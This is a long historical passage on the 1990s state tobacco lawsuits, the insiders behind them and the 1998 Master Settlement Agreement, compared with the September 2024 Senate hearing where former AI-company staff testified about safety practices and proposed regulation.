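Insiders influenced the 2009 Act indirectly. They had helped the FDA write its 1996 rule, and Congress ordered the agency to reissue that rule with few changes. It took effect on 22 June 2010, nearly 14 years after the FDA first adopted it, although courts blocked the requirement for black-and-white advertisements. Congress could have legislated without hearing from any insider, since the companies' own documents had been public for years by 2009.

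## The state lawsuits and the 1998 tobacco settlement

Congress could read the cigarette companies' internal documents in 2009 largely because state governments had gone to court for them in the 1990s. Mississippi sued first, on 23 May 1994, less than four weeks after DeNoble and Mele testified to Waxman's subcommittee. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, could obtain evidence without the colleagues' votes that Waxman needed, as long as a judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

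### A claim for Medicaid costs

The idea came from Mike Lewis, a lawyer who had studied with Moore at the University of Mississippi. In Frontline's *Michael Moore*, an interview from early 1998, Moore recalled that Lewis called him about a secretary's mother who was dying of heart disease, which Lewis attributed to smoking. She had sold everything she owned, and Medicaid, the health insurance for poor people funded by the states and the federal government, was paying for her care. Lewis couldn't help her, but he wondered whether the state could sue to recover the money it was spending. Moore asked another classmate, Richard Scruggs, to work on the theory, and they spent more than a year researching it and testing it with legal experts.

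Smokers and their families had been suing the tobacco companies for 40 years without collecting any damages. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, was still using the industry's free-choice defence in the 1996 television interview that Lautenberg reprinted, saying "People choose to smoke. People choose to stop smoking."

Mississippi was not responsible for its patients' smoking, but its Medicaid programme had to pay their bills however careless they had been. Moore argued that the companies had conspired for 40 years to hide the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine, and should repay what this had cost the state. The state also did not need to show what had made any one patient ill, because it could use statistics to estimate how much of its Medicaid spending was due to smoking.

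The companies replied that the state was only standing in for its patients, so any defence that worked against a smoker should work against the state too. This was a serious objection. Florida's legislature passed a law in 1994 to bar such defences in its own suit, and Iowa's Supreme Court rejected that state's claim for medical costs in 1998. The companies also argued that smokers cost the public less than it seemed, since they paid cigarette taxes and died before collecting years of other benefits. No state's case reached a verdict, so nobody knows whether Moore's theory would have survived a trial and an appeal.

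Moore filed the suit in his home town, Pascagoula, in a chancery court, where a judge decides cases without a jury. He told Frontline that a poll had shown Mississippians opposing the suit by about two to one, which may explain why he preferred a judge. The companies failed to move the case to a federal court or get a jury. The governor also sued Moore, who attributed that lawsuit to pressure from the industry, and the state's Supreme Court took about a year to let the case go ahead.

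An R.J. Reynolds spokeswoman called Mississippi's suit "an unprecedented ploy" when Moore filed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi Settles Its Tobacco Industry Suit*. By July 1997, 39 other states had filed similar suits. Moore travelled the country recruiting their attorneys general and told them how much proof he had, much of which came from two insiders.

### Williams's papers and Wigand's secrecy agreement

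Merrill Williams, the paralegal who had taken Brown & Williamson's papers from its law firm, brought them to Moore in Pascagoula in 1994. Moore, who had prosecuted criminals for years, said he had never met a more frightened witness. Williams handed him the 1963 memo about selling an addictive drug. In Frontline's *Smoking Gun* (2008), Moore said he had thought the first document alone could put tobacco executives "behind bars". He sent copies to Waxman's subcommittee, the Justice Department and the FDA, and kept a set for his own case.

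Moore justified using the stolen papers by arguing that they were evidence of a crime, because they contradicted what the executives had just sworn to Congress. Brown & Williamson could still argue that the papers were privileged and that Williams had no right to take them. Jeffrey Wigand could tell a court what he had seen and heard at the company, but a lifelong secrecy agreement bound him.

Wigand had recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995. CBS cancelled the broadcast because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for interfering with the agreement. In November the company sued Wigand instead, in Kentucky, where he lived and it had its headquarters. A judge there temporarily ordered him not to talk about the company's research. The company said he had broken his contract and was secretly offering himself as an expert witness after taking severance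 pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995).

### The deposition in Pascagoula

Moore subpoenaed Wigand for a deposition. One state's subpoena does not ordinarily bind a witness living in another, so Wigand had to choose to travel to Mississippi. Once he was there, the state's court process legally required him to answer, and he could cite that duty against his contract.

The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* reported that Brown & Williamson had obtained an order in Kentucky to stop Wigand's testimony, and that a Mississippi judge had ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in his state. The order still applied to Wigand personally, and Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld it on 29 November, the day he testified. He risked punishment for contempt of court when he went home, and had a hearing there on 26 January.

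Wigand spent several hours that day with lawyers from the Justice Department's antitrust division before giving the deposition. Lawyers for Brown & Williamson and R.J. Reynolds attended the deposition. William Myers, the judge in Moore's case, sealed the testimony until further notice, so neither side could discuss it.

The Seattle Times did not report Myers's reasons for the seal, but it was a sensible compromise because the company claimed that Wigand was disclosing trade secrets and its lawyers had not yet cross-examined him. Sealing the testimony let the state collect evidence without settling the trade-secret claim. Moore expected Wigand to need several more weeks to finish, after which the state could ask the judge to make the deposition public. News organisations including The New York Times, CNN and CBS petitioned the court to unseal it without waiting for him to finish.

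*Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995) dates the Mississippi ruling to early December, but the newspaper had reported it by 30 November, so the earlier date is more likely. The committee also reported that Kentucky's Supreme Court suspended the order against Wigand in early December and agreed to hear his appeal. By then he had testified in defiance of the order, and Brown & Williamson had asked for him to be held in contempt.

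### The leak and the attack on the witness

On 26 January 1996, the date set for the contempt hearing, The Wall Street Journal published the sealed deposition. In it, Wigand repeated under oath what he had told CBS about Thomas Sandefur and the nicotine-delivery business. He said a company lawyer had deleted 12 pages on safer cigarettes from the minutes of a research meeting. He also said the company had kept coumarin, a flavouring he considered dangerous, in its pipe tobacco over his objections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* summarised the main allegations the same week.

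The allegation about the minutes shows why the states needed witnesses as well as documents. If a lawyer had removed the discussion, only someone who had attended the meeting or seen the original minutes could reveal the omission. The lawyer, Kendrick Wells, denied under oath altering the minutes. Brown & Williamson said its use of coumarin had been entirely safe and that it had since stopped using it.

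Nobody has established who leaked the deposition. In May, Moore sought permission to question John Scanlon, a public relations consultant for Brown & Williamson, and accused him of giving information from the deposition to *60 Minutes* and The Wall Street Journal, according to PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR*. Scanlon was certainly briefing reporters against Wigand, but Moore was one of the people suing the industry, who had more to gain from publication than the company did.

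After the leak, CBS broadcast its interview on 4 February. The newspaper had already published Wigand's main allegations, which made it harder for Brown & Williamson to claim that a broadcast would reveal its secrets.

The company's investigators had by then compiled a 500-page dossier accusing Wigand of shoplifting, spousal abuse and lying about his past. The Wall Street Journal checked the main claims and found scanty or contradictory evidence for many of the serious ones. Wigand, who had earned more than $300,000 a year at the company, was now teaching at a high school for $30,000 and going through a divorce.

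Brown & Williamson's fairer complaint was that its lawyers had not yet cross-examined Wigand. They planned to do so in May 1996 in the company's own lawsuit, but Wigand's lawyers, with help from Justice Department prosecutors, got the session postponed until July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Delays Deposition of Whistle-Blower in Tobacco Case* (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites* reported that about two dozen journalists watched the session from a conference room at the company's headquarters. A federal prosecutor sat in to make sure the questioning did not damage the criminal investigation.

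Wigand also depended on people who wanted him to testify. Scruggs was both his lawyer and Mississippi's lead lawyer in the case. Moore said his side had hired lawyers for Wigand and Williams because nobody else would defend them, and CBS had agreed to cover Wigand's costs in the company's suit. This support probably made his testimony possible, but it also gave the industry a reason to call him partisan. Tobacco companies were still making that accusation years later. Legal Newsline's *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness* reported that a West Virginia judge was examining the finances of a foundation that paid him $125,000 a year.

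Moore could offer Wigand good lawyers and a court willing to hear him, but Wigand faced Brown & Williamson's suit for more than a year and a half, until the company dropped it as part of the national deal of June 1997.

### Liggett's two settlements

Liggett, a small cigarette maker with about 2% of the American market, settled with the states twice, so accounts that mention only one deal differ on when it broke with the industry. The first settlement, in March 1996, covered Florida, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi and West Virginia. The second covered 22 states. StateAG.org's *The Tobacco Settlement*, a collection of recollections from the attorneys general and their deputies, includes a picture of the news conference about it on 20 March 1997.

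Moore told Frontline that the talks began through a lawyer who knew the lawyer of Bennett LeBow, the financier who controlled Liggett. The two sides met secretly in several cities because Moore thought the larger companies would try to destroy Liggett if they found out. Moore wanted five states in the first deal. Minnesota turned him down, so Louisiana filed a lawsuit to join.

Liggett agreed to pay the states and cooperate with them, which no cigarette company had done before. The sums were small, and its motives were at least partly commercial, since a company of its size could not have survived losing one large case. In its second deal, Liggett admitted that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that the industry had aimed its marketing at young people. It also promised to hand over documents, including papers from meetings where the companies' lawyers had planned their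 joint defence. The other manufacturers went to court to block the release of these papers, arguing that the legal privilege belonged to all of the companies.

The admissions contradicted what the industry's executives had sworn to in 1994. But they revealed little about what had happened inside Philip Morris or R.J. Reynolds, and a rival could dismiss them as concessions Liggett had made to get a cheap settlement. The shared legal papers were potentially more useful because they came from the whole industry.

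### Minnesota's 30 million pages

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued in August 1994 with a large health insurer. His lawyers, led by Michael Ciresi, put most of their effort into discovery. They made the companies produce about 30 million pages, which went into a document depository. The companies withheld many other documents as privileged, but the judge ordered them to surrender about 39,000 after finding evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which declined in April 1998 to block the order.

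The trial began in January 1998, and members of Congress were soon quoting the exhibits. That month Representative Sherrod Brown of Ohio read from a Lorillard memo on the success of its Newport brand: "The base of our business is the high school student." Minnesota's lawyers had used the memo in court earlier that week. Steven Goldstone, head of R.J. Reynolds's parent company, also had to answer questions about a 20-year-old memo on establishing a new brand among smokers aged 14 to 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Execs Get Cool Reception at House Hearing*. He said it troubled him as a chief executive and as a father.

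Lawyers for the two states disagreed about what had beaten the industry. Moore's interviewer suggested that the keys were "two whistle blowers and a defector", meaning Williams, Wigand and Liggett, and Moore agreed that the states could not have succeeded without them. He complained that people in Minnesota considered Williams and Wigand unimportant. The Minnesota team thought Moore was a good advocate but that its own lawyers were doing the real legal work. Moore replied that he had read the documents himself and shared everything he had. He said Minnesota wanted other states to sign agreements and keep quiet about the papers they saw.

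Others gave more weight to the documents. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California who analysed Williams's documents with colleagues in 1995, told *60 Minutes* that Brown & Williamson and its parent company had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Richard Hurt and Channing Robertson, who testified for Minnesota as expert witnesses, drew on documents from the case to write a history of the industry's nicotine research. John Banzhaf, a law professor and longtime opponent of the industry, thought that the companies paid Mississippi so much because they wanted to avoid a trial that would air their internal documents.

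The companies' documents were stronger evidence than the insiders' testimony. Lawyers could attack a witness's character, for example by accusing him of padding his expense claims, but they could not discredit a 1975 marketing memo that way. The documents also covered several companies over decades, whereas Wigand had spent about four years at one. But the two insiders came first. Moore had Williams's papers before he sued, and he had Wigand's testimony more than two years before the Minnesota trial, when he was still trying to persuade other states that the industry could lose. Williams is hard to classify as either kind of source, since he was an insider who contributed almost entirely documents.

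Moore gave a longer list of causes when Frontline asked him why the industry had decided to negotiate. He mentioned press coverage, the FDA rule, the president's support, congressional hearings, health campaigners and the growth in lawsuits from one to about 40.

### The national deal of June 1997

The companies approached the White House hoping to reach Moore, and President Clinton's aide Bruce Lindsey asked him to meet them. Moore insisted that chief executives come in person. At the first session, in a hotel ballroom, he met Goldstone and Geoffrey Bible, the chairman of Philip Morris. Moore thought Goldstone was sincerely tired of being called a drug dealer.

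On 20 June 1997 the two sides announced a deal worth $368.5 billion. The companies would pay the states, accept advertising limits and FDA enforcement, and fund programmes to help people stop smoking. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 5 February 1998, its chairman, Henry Hyde, described what they would get in return. The House Judiciary Committee's *Civil Liability Portions of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1998) records the terms:

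- no class actions without the companies' consent;
- no punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, for past misconduct;
- a limit on what the companies paid in damages each year, starting at $2 billion and rising to $5 billion.

If smokers had won $3 billion in the first year, for example, the companies would have paid $2 billion and carried the rest over.

Attorneys general could not take away the rights of smokers who were not part of their lawsuits, so the deal needed an Act of Congress. Kessler and Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, objected that the deal would make it hard for the FDA to reduce nicotine and would penalize the companies too lightly if teenage smoking did not fall. Waxman thought the industry could afford to pay far more. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, compared the deal to a plea bargain and said the companies should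 release all the evidence first.

The companies had offered to do part of this a week earlier, when their chief executives told the House Commerce Committee that they would publish the 30 million Minnesota pages. Four of the five executives now said that smoking could be called addictive, but none of the 30 members who spoke would endorse the deal.

The Senate worked instead on a bill by John McCain, an Arizona Republican, which would have cost the industry more and given it much less legal protection. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and advertised heavily against the bill. On 17 June its supporters won 57 votes to end debate, three fewer than they needed, and the bill failed.

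### The separate settlements

Without waiting for Congress, Moore settled Mississippi's lawsuit on 3 July 1997, days before the trial was due to start, for almost four times what the state had asked for in court. The first $170 million arrived that month, and the Los Angeles Times noted that the major tobacco companies had never before paid damages over smoking. Florida and Texas settled as their trial dates came up. Minnesota Public Radio's *Michael Moore on Settlement* put the total for the three states at $30 billion. Of the four states, only Minnesota went through a full trial, and it settled in May 1998, just before the jury could decide.

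| Date | Parties | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1997 | National deal | $368.5 billion (never took effect) |
| 3 July 1997 | Mississippi | Nearly $3.4 billion |
| August 1997 | Florida | About $11 billion |
| January 1998 | Texas | Just over $15 billion |
| May 1998 | Minnesota | About $6 billion |
| 23 November 1998 | The other 46 states | About $205 billion |

The first three states to settle had negotiated clauses entitling them to better terms if a later state obtained them, so their totals rose after Minnesota settled.

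### The Master Settlement Agreement

After the Senate bill failed, the remaining states negotiated a smaller deal that did not need Congress. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* on 23 November 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The companies denied every allegation, and the states gave up their claims for health costs. Individual smokers kept their right to sue, and the agreement did not ban class actions or cap damages.

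The main marketing limits for companies that signed were:

- no advertising aimed at people under 18, and no cartoon characters;
- no billboards, or advertisements on public transport or in stadiums and shopping malls;
- no payments to put cigarettes in films, television programmes or video games;
- no brand names on clothing and other merchandise;
- no free samples except in places closed to minors;
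- one sponsored event a year under a brand name, and none at concerts or in the main team sports.

The settlement still allowed shops to display advertisements of up to 14 square feet and Brown & Williamson to sponsor a country music or jazz festival. The states could use the companies' remaining billboard leases for anti-smoking advertisements, with the companies paying the rent. The companies agreed not to lobby against certain state measures to reduce youth smoking, but they could still oppose tobacco taxes.

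The agreement abolished the industry's three joint bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They had to preserve their records on smoking and health. Any new trade association would have to keep minutes of its board meetings and hire lawyers who did not also represent its members.

The 1998 settlement required the companies to put the documents they produced in the states' lawsuits on public websites within 180 days, with an index, and to maintain the sites until 30 June 2010. They also had to add documents from new smoking lawsuits within 45 days of producing them. They could withhold anything they still claimed was privileged or a trade secret. The federal racketeering judgment later extended public access.

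The companies agreed to initial payments of about $12.7 billion over five years. Annual payments began at $4.5 billion in 2000, rose in steps to $9 billion in 2018 and continue forever. These are base amounts, and the actual payments rise with inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Each company pays according to its current market share, so the charge works much like a tax on each pack. The companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack the day they signed.

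The companies also paid for a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking. It was to receive $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion over the first five years for public education.

### Criticisms and replies

The agreement did not require the states to spend the money on preventing smoking. It barred the companies from lobbying to divert the money to purposes unrelated to tobacco or health, but legislators could still divert it themselves. Congress's auditors found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30% of the money toward health care, about 23% toward budget shortfalls and less than 4% toward tobacco control.

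Defenders reply that the states had sued to recover money they had already spent, and that an attorney general cannot bind future legislatures. That is a good legal answer, but in the agreement's preamble the states described the payments as funding for public health. The prevention money the attorneys general did secure went to the foundation, where legislatures could not divert it. Smoking among high school students fell from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The price rise, the foundation's advertising and other state policies probably all contributed, but their effects are hard to separate.

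Critics also accuse the states of protecting the large companies from competition. Manufacturers that had not signed would owe nothing and could sell cigarettes more cheaply, so the companies negotiated lower payments if the agreement caused them to lose market share. Each percentage point lost beyond the first two reduced the payments by 3%, up to a certain level. If the companies' combined share had fallen ten points below its 1997 level, their payments would have dropped by 24%.

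A state could escape this cut by passing and enforcing a law that removed the outsiders' cost advantage, in practice by requiring them to put money into escrow for each cigarette they sold. An exempt state's share of the cut shifted to the others, so a state without such a law could lose its entire payment for the year. All 46 states passed one. Their attorneys general argued that cheap cigarettes from outsiders would have undone the price rise that was discouraging people from smoking, and federal appeals courts rejected antitrust challenges. Both sides are partly right, because the high prices that reduced smoking also protected the companies that had signed, and the states' income now depended on those companies' sales.

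The agreement did not regulate the cigarette itself, so companies could keep adjusting nicotine and using ammonia. In the attorneys general's defense, they had sought FDA enforcement in the 1997 deal, which Congress did not pass, and a contract with the companies could not give a federal agency new powers. The agreement's marketing limits did not depend on the FDA's rule, so they stayed in force when the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000.

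One clause forbids manufacturers from agreeing with each other to suppress research on smoking and health. A single company could still close its own laboratory and hold the scientists to their secrecy agreements, as Philip Morris had done in 1984, without breaking that clause.

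## The September 2024 Senate hearing of AI insiders

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders of AI companies testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They described companies that were developing AI faster than they could make it safe, mostly without breaking any law. They had no suppressed experiment like DeNoble's to reveal, and no stolen papers like those Merrill Williams brought to Mississippi.

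Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, it was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had testified in May 2023. Hawley said that executives with a financial interest had given the subcommittee rosy predictions, and that this hearing would start to test them.

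The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses:

- William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI working on ways to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024;
- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023;
- Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had started Google's Ethical AI team;
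- David Evan Harris, who worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

Blumenthal oversimplified when he said that all four witnesses had left over concerns about safety. Google had dismissed Mitchell in 2021 for what it called breaches of its security rules, after she criticised its treatment of a colleague. Toner gave up her board seat in the deal that brought Altman back after the board had dismissed him.

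### What the witnesses had seen

Saunders made the most specific accusation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. His evidence was first-hand, and the company's security records could have confirmed or refuted it. But in the full record of the hearing, which Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, no senator asked him when the weaknesses existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

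He also said OpenAI often gave customers a product's release date before deciding how much safety testing to do, and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers. His own team, Superalignment, was supposed to find ways to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. The team no longer existed, and he said its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

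Toner was more guarded. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, but said he respected the limits on what she could discuss. She gave two examples that the press had already reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a later model, GPT-4o, the day before a Google event, while some employees worried that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had left the board before the GPT-4o launch, so her second example was not first-hand.

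Hawley then read her a passage from Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which said that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it. He asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that the description could be accurate but left open how much testing was enough and who decided. She said a safety team might help design a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before the launch and do what it could. Her answer was fair to OpenAI, and it left Hawley with no contradiction between an executive and an insider to pursue.

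Mitchell and Harris gave similar accounts of careers at Google and Meta. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, explained that Google gave promotions and pay rises to people who launched things. She and her colleagues therefore designed "model cards", short documents that record what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A model card could be launched, so ethical work could count towards a promotion. Harris recalled an acquaintance telling him that he had picked a bad team, because the most its members could achieve was that something didn't happen. Meta had since disbanded both safety teams he had worked on.

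Harris also repeated a story he said circulated in at least two of the largest technology companies. In the story, regulators are a bear chasing a group of runners, and the bear eats the slowest, so a company only needs to be a little better on safety than its worst competitor.

Two of the witnesses, Harris and Mitchell, had a pointed exchange about a free image generator called Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers at Stanford had reported in December 2023 that a data set used to train image generators contained images of child sexual abuse. Harris said that companies had done little about the resulting models until he wrote to several of them for an article a few weeks before the hearing. One then removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but other copies remained on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist. She said she had not known this. She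 added that anyone who searched training data for such images risked breaking the law, and that researchers needed the government's help to do it.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Toner testified mainly about how differently Washington and AI companies saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined loosely as AI about as smart as a human. People in Washington tended to dismiss it as science fiction or marketing. Several companies were seriously trying to build it, and many people inside them thought they could succeed within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three. Many of the same people thought it might be disastrous. Toner knew these people well, so she was a good witness to what they believed, though not necessarily to whether they were right. She said she did not know how long the country had to prepare.

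Saunders thought that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, which would be September 2027, and put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time at 10% or more. His main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He told the senators that it had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal at an international programming contest he had trained for at school. But according to OpenAI's announcement, a version of o1 with extra training in programming had finished around the middle of the field under the contest's rules. It passed the gold-medal mark only when the company let it submit 10,000 answers to each problem. The panel did not include a witness from OpenAI who could have corrected him.

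Mitchell disagreed with the other two about AGI. She said she didn't know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence, and preferred systems built for particular tasks, which developers could test properly. In her written testimony she argued that a model's behaviour follows largely from its training data, so developers who train a model on hacking instructions should expect it to be able to help a hacker. She thought developers lacked a science of how data affect behaviour, and compared their work to baking without knowing what each ingredient does.

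Harris, a sociologist by training, was unsure how worried to be about extinction. He had attended conferences with hundreds of computer scientists who were working to prevent it, and found that they wanted almost the same laws he did.

### What they asked for

The witnesses therefore tried to offer policies that made sense whether or not AGI was close. Toner asked for six:

- disclosure requirements for companies building high-stakes systems;
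- public money for research on measuring AI and making it safe;
- independent auditors, whom a federal authority might license;
- legal protection for employees who report dangers;
- faster government hiring of technical experts;
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI does harm.

Mitchell wanted research grants and a duty to document training data and foreseeable risks. Under her proposal, companies could show the sensitive parts to accredited auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Saunders asked for testing by outsiders before and after release, and for an independent oversight body. Harris wanted to license companies, make them liable for their products, and require them to embed hard-to-remove markers in AI-generated content. He had watched lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which made requirements optional.

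Blumenthal asked them about whistleblowers. Saunders said that employees did not know which part of the government understood their concerns, and that the law should protect reports of serious risks as well as reports of suspected crimes. Toner said the distinction mattered for AI because few rules governed the industry, so many worrying practices were legal. She said employees had to guess whether existing statutes covered reports about those practices. Blumenthal called this a very important point.

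The licensing proposal was less convincing under questioning. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Harris what good a licence would do. Harris compared it to the licences of doctors and lawyers, who can lose them for breaking a professional code. Asked what the AI code should contain, he said that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give damaging advice. A regulator would need something much more precise. Kennedy told the panel that the American people did not understand the witnesses, "and frankly, many times, neither do I."

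The witnesses also made their proposals sound more alike than they were. Toner called hers "light touch" and thought they would not slow innovation at all. That is believable for research grants and disclosure, but a federal licence for every high-risk system would burden companies much more, and a company as rich as Google could bear that more easily than a new competitor.

### OpenAI's replies

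OpenAI had answered some of these criticisms before the hearing. In July, Senator Brian Schatz and several colleagues had written to Altman about press reports on the company's safety and employment practices. In their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), they asked how the company checked its progress on its public safety commitments and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the company would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research over several years, and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual. In August, OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine its models. On 16 September,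 the day before the hearing, it announced that a safety committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay releases.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to Saunders's account of its access controls. Kwon's promise is hard to compare with Saunders's complaint that his team lacked resources. Both could be true, since the promise covered several years and the letter did not define safety research. Figures for the computing time the team requested and received would have settled the matter. Other members of Congress wrote to Altman that summer, including Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who became the full committee's chairman in January 2025, and Warren and Trahan, in *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*. Members can request figures on computing time by letter, but the company can choose what to send.

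### The differences from April 1994

Waxman had put the tobacco executives under oath two weeks before he heard DeNoble and Mele, so reporters could compare the two hearings while people still remembered the first. No company executive testified with the AI insiders. Altman had testified 16 months earlier, and his sworn testimony included no claim as simple as "nicotine is not addictive."

The AI companies' leaders had said openly that their technology might be very dangerous. Toner's written testimony quotes Altman describing the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. The tobacco scientists had shown that a company knew about a hazard it denied, whereas the AI witnesses were trying to show that companies did too little about a hazard they admitted. That is a question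 of degree and much harder to prove in one hearing.

Internal documents would have helped, as they did in the tobacco hearings, where Waxman had a summary of the rat study and his colleagues could ask Philip Morris why the study had never appeared in a journal. Saunders attached an open letter that he and other AI company employees had published in June, calling for a right to warn the public. Harris submitted an advocacy group's report and a selection of chief executives' statements in favour of regulation. All of this was already public. Nobody on the panel produced an internal memo, a test result or a security log, and the transcript shows no senator asking for one.

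The witnesses came by invitation and testified under oath. Toner twice limited her answers because of limits on what she could disclose, and a subpoena would have given her a stronger reason to go further. Blumenthal and Hawley agreed about AI, so they might have obtained a subpoena for her or for OpenAI's records. Blumenthal also chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where he could issue a subpoena alone, but he is not known to have subpoenaed OpenAI. He may have thought willing witnesses were enough, since he already had a policy in mind and wanted support for it.

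### What became of the proposals

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline of an AI law in September 2023, with licensing, an independent oversight body, disclosure, labels on AI content and liability for harm. At the hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped to have the text ready "very, very shortly". TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* noted that several AI bills were awaiting floor votes and that Congress had passed none, which was still true two days after the hearing. When that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the outline had not become a bill.

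| Proposal | Who asked for it | Position on 3 January 2025 | Later bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and an oversight body | Harris, Saunders | Outline only | None with licensing from Blumenthal and Hawley |
| Testing by outsiders | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | No requirement | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
| Liability for harm | Toner, Harris | Bill on legal immunity died | AI LEAD Act, September 2025 |
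| Protection for reporting lawful dangers | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | No law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 |
| Labels on AI-made election content | Harris | Bill died | Outside the scope of the three bills above |

Blumenthal and Hawley also wrote the bill on legal immunity. It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, Tech Policy Press reported in 2023. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

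The House was also moving, but more cautiously. Its science committee approved eleven AI bills in September 2024, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). One would have required the government's standards agency to study whether companies should voluntarily report AI safety incidents, whereas Saunders had asked for mandatory testing with shared results. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

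Bills about harm that had already happened got further. In July, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had tried to pass two bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent (Center for Civil Rights and Technology, 2024). At the hearing she complained that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was holding them up, and neither passed before the November election. A third bill, which let people sue over sexually explicit AI images of themselves, had passed the Senate that summer and was still waiting in the House two days after the hearing (Axios, 2024). The House did not pass it, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026. The Take It Down Act, introduced three months before the insiders testified, became law in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

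On the day Harris testified about two California election bills he had worked on, the governor signed them. The bills required large websites to remove or label certain deceptive AI content and banned some of it near elections. A federal judge had struck down both by the end of August 2025.

Blumenthal lost his chairmanship in January 2025, after Republicans won the Senate, much as Waxman had lost his 30 years earlier. But his partner Hawley, now in the majority, took over a different Judiciary subcommittee, which heard Sarah Wynn-Williams that April. In September he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. That is close to what Saunders had asked for. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin also introduced a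 bill that month that would let people sue over AI systems as defective products.

Few senators, if any, appear to credit the hearing with any of these bills. Blumenthal and Hawley had been calling for independent oversight for a year before they heard Saunders. Before the hearing, Grassley had also written to OpenAI about its secrecy agreements, citing the employees' open letter and reports in The Washington Post. Three of the original cosponsors of his whistleblower bill, Hawley, Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, had questioned the insiders in September. The hearing may have influenced them, but each had worked on technology bills for years.

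### No regulator, plaintiff or accident

In 1994 the FDA was looking for evidence of what cigarette makers intended, so it could use DeNoble's testimony immediately. No federal agency had a similar immediate use for Saunders's testimony. The AI Safety Institute could test models only because the companies had agreed. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for deceiving the public, but Toner had just said that Altman's general description of OpenAI's testing could be accurate.

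She had also asked Congress to write into law a reporting requirement that the Commerce Department had proposed six days earlier for developers of the most powerful models. The proposal rested on an executive order by President Biden, which, unlike an Act of Congress, a later president could revoke alone. President Trump did so on the day he took office, before the requirement had taken effect.

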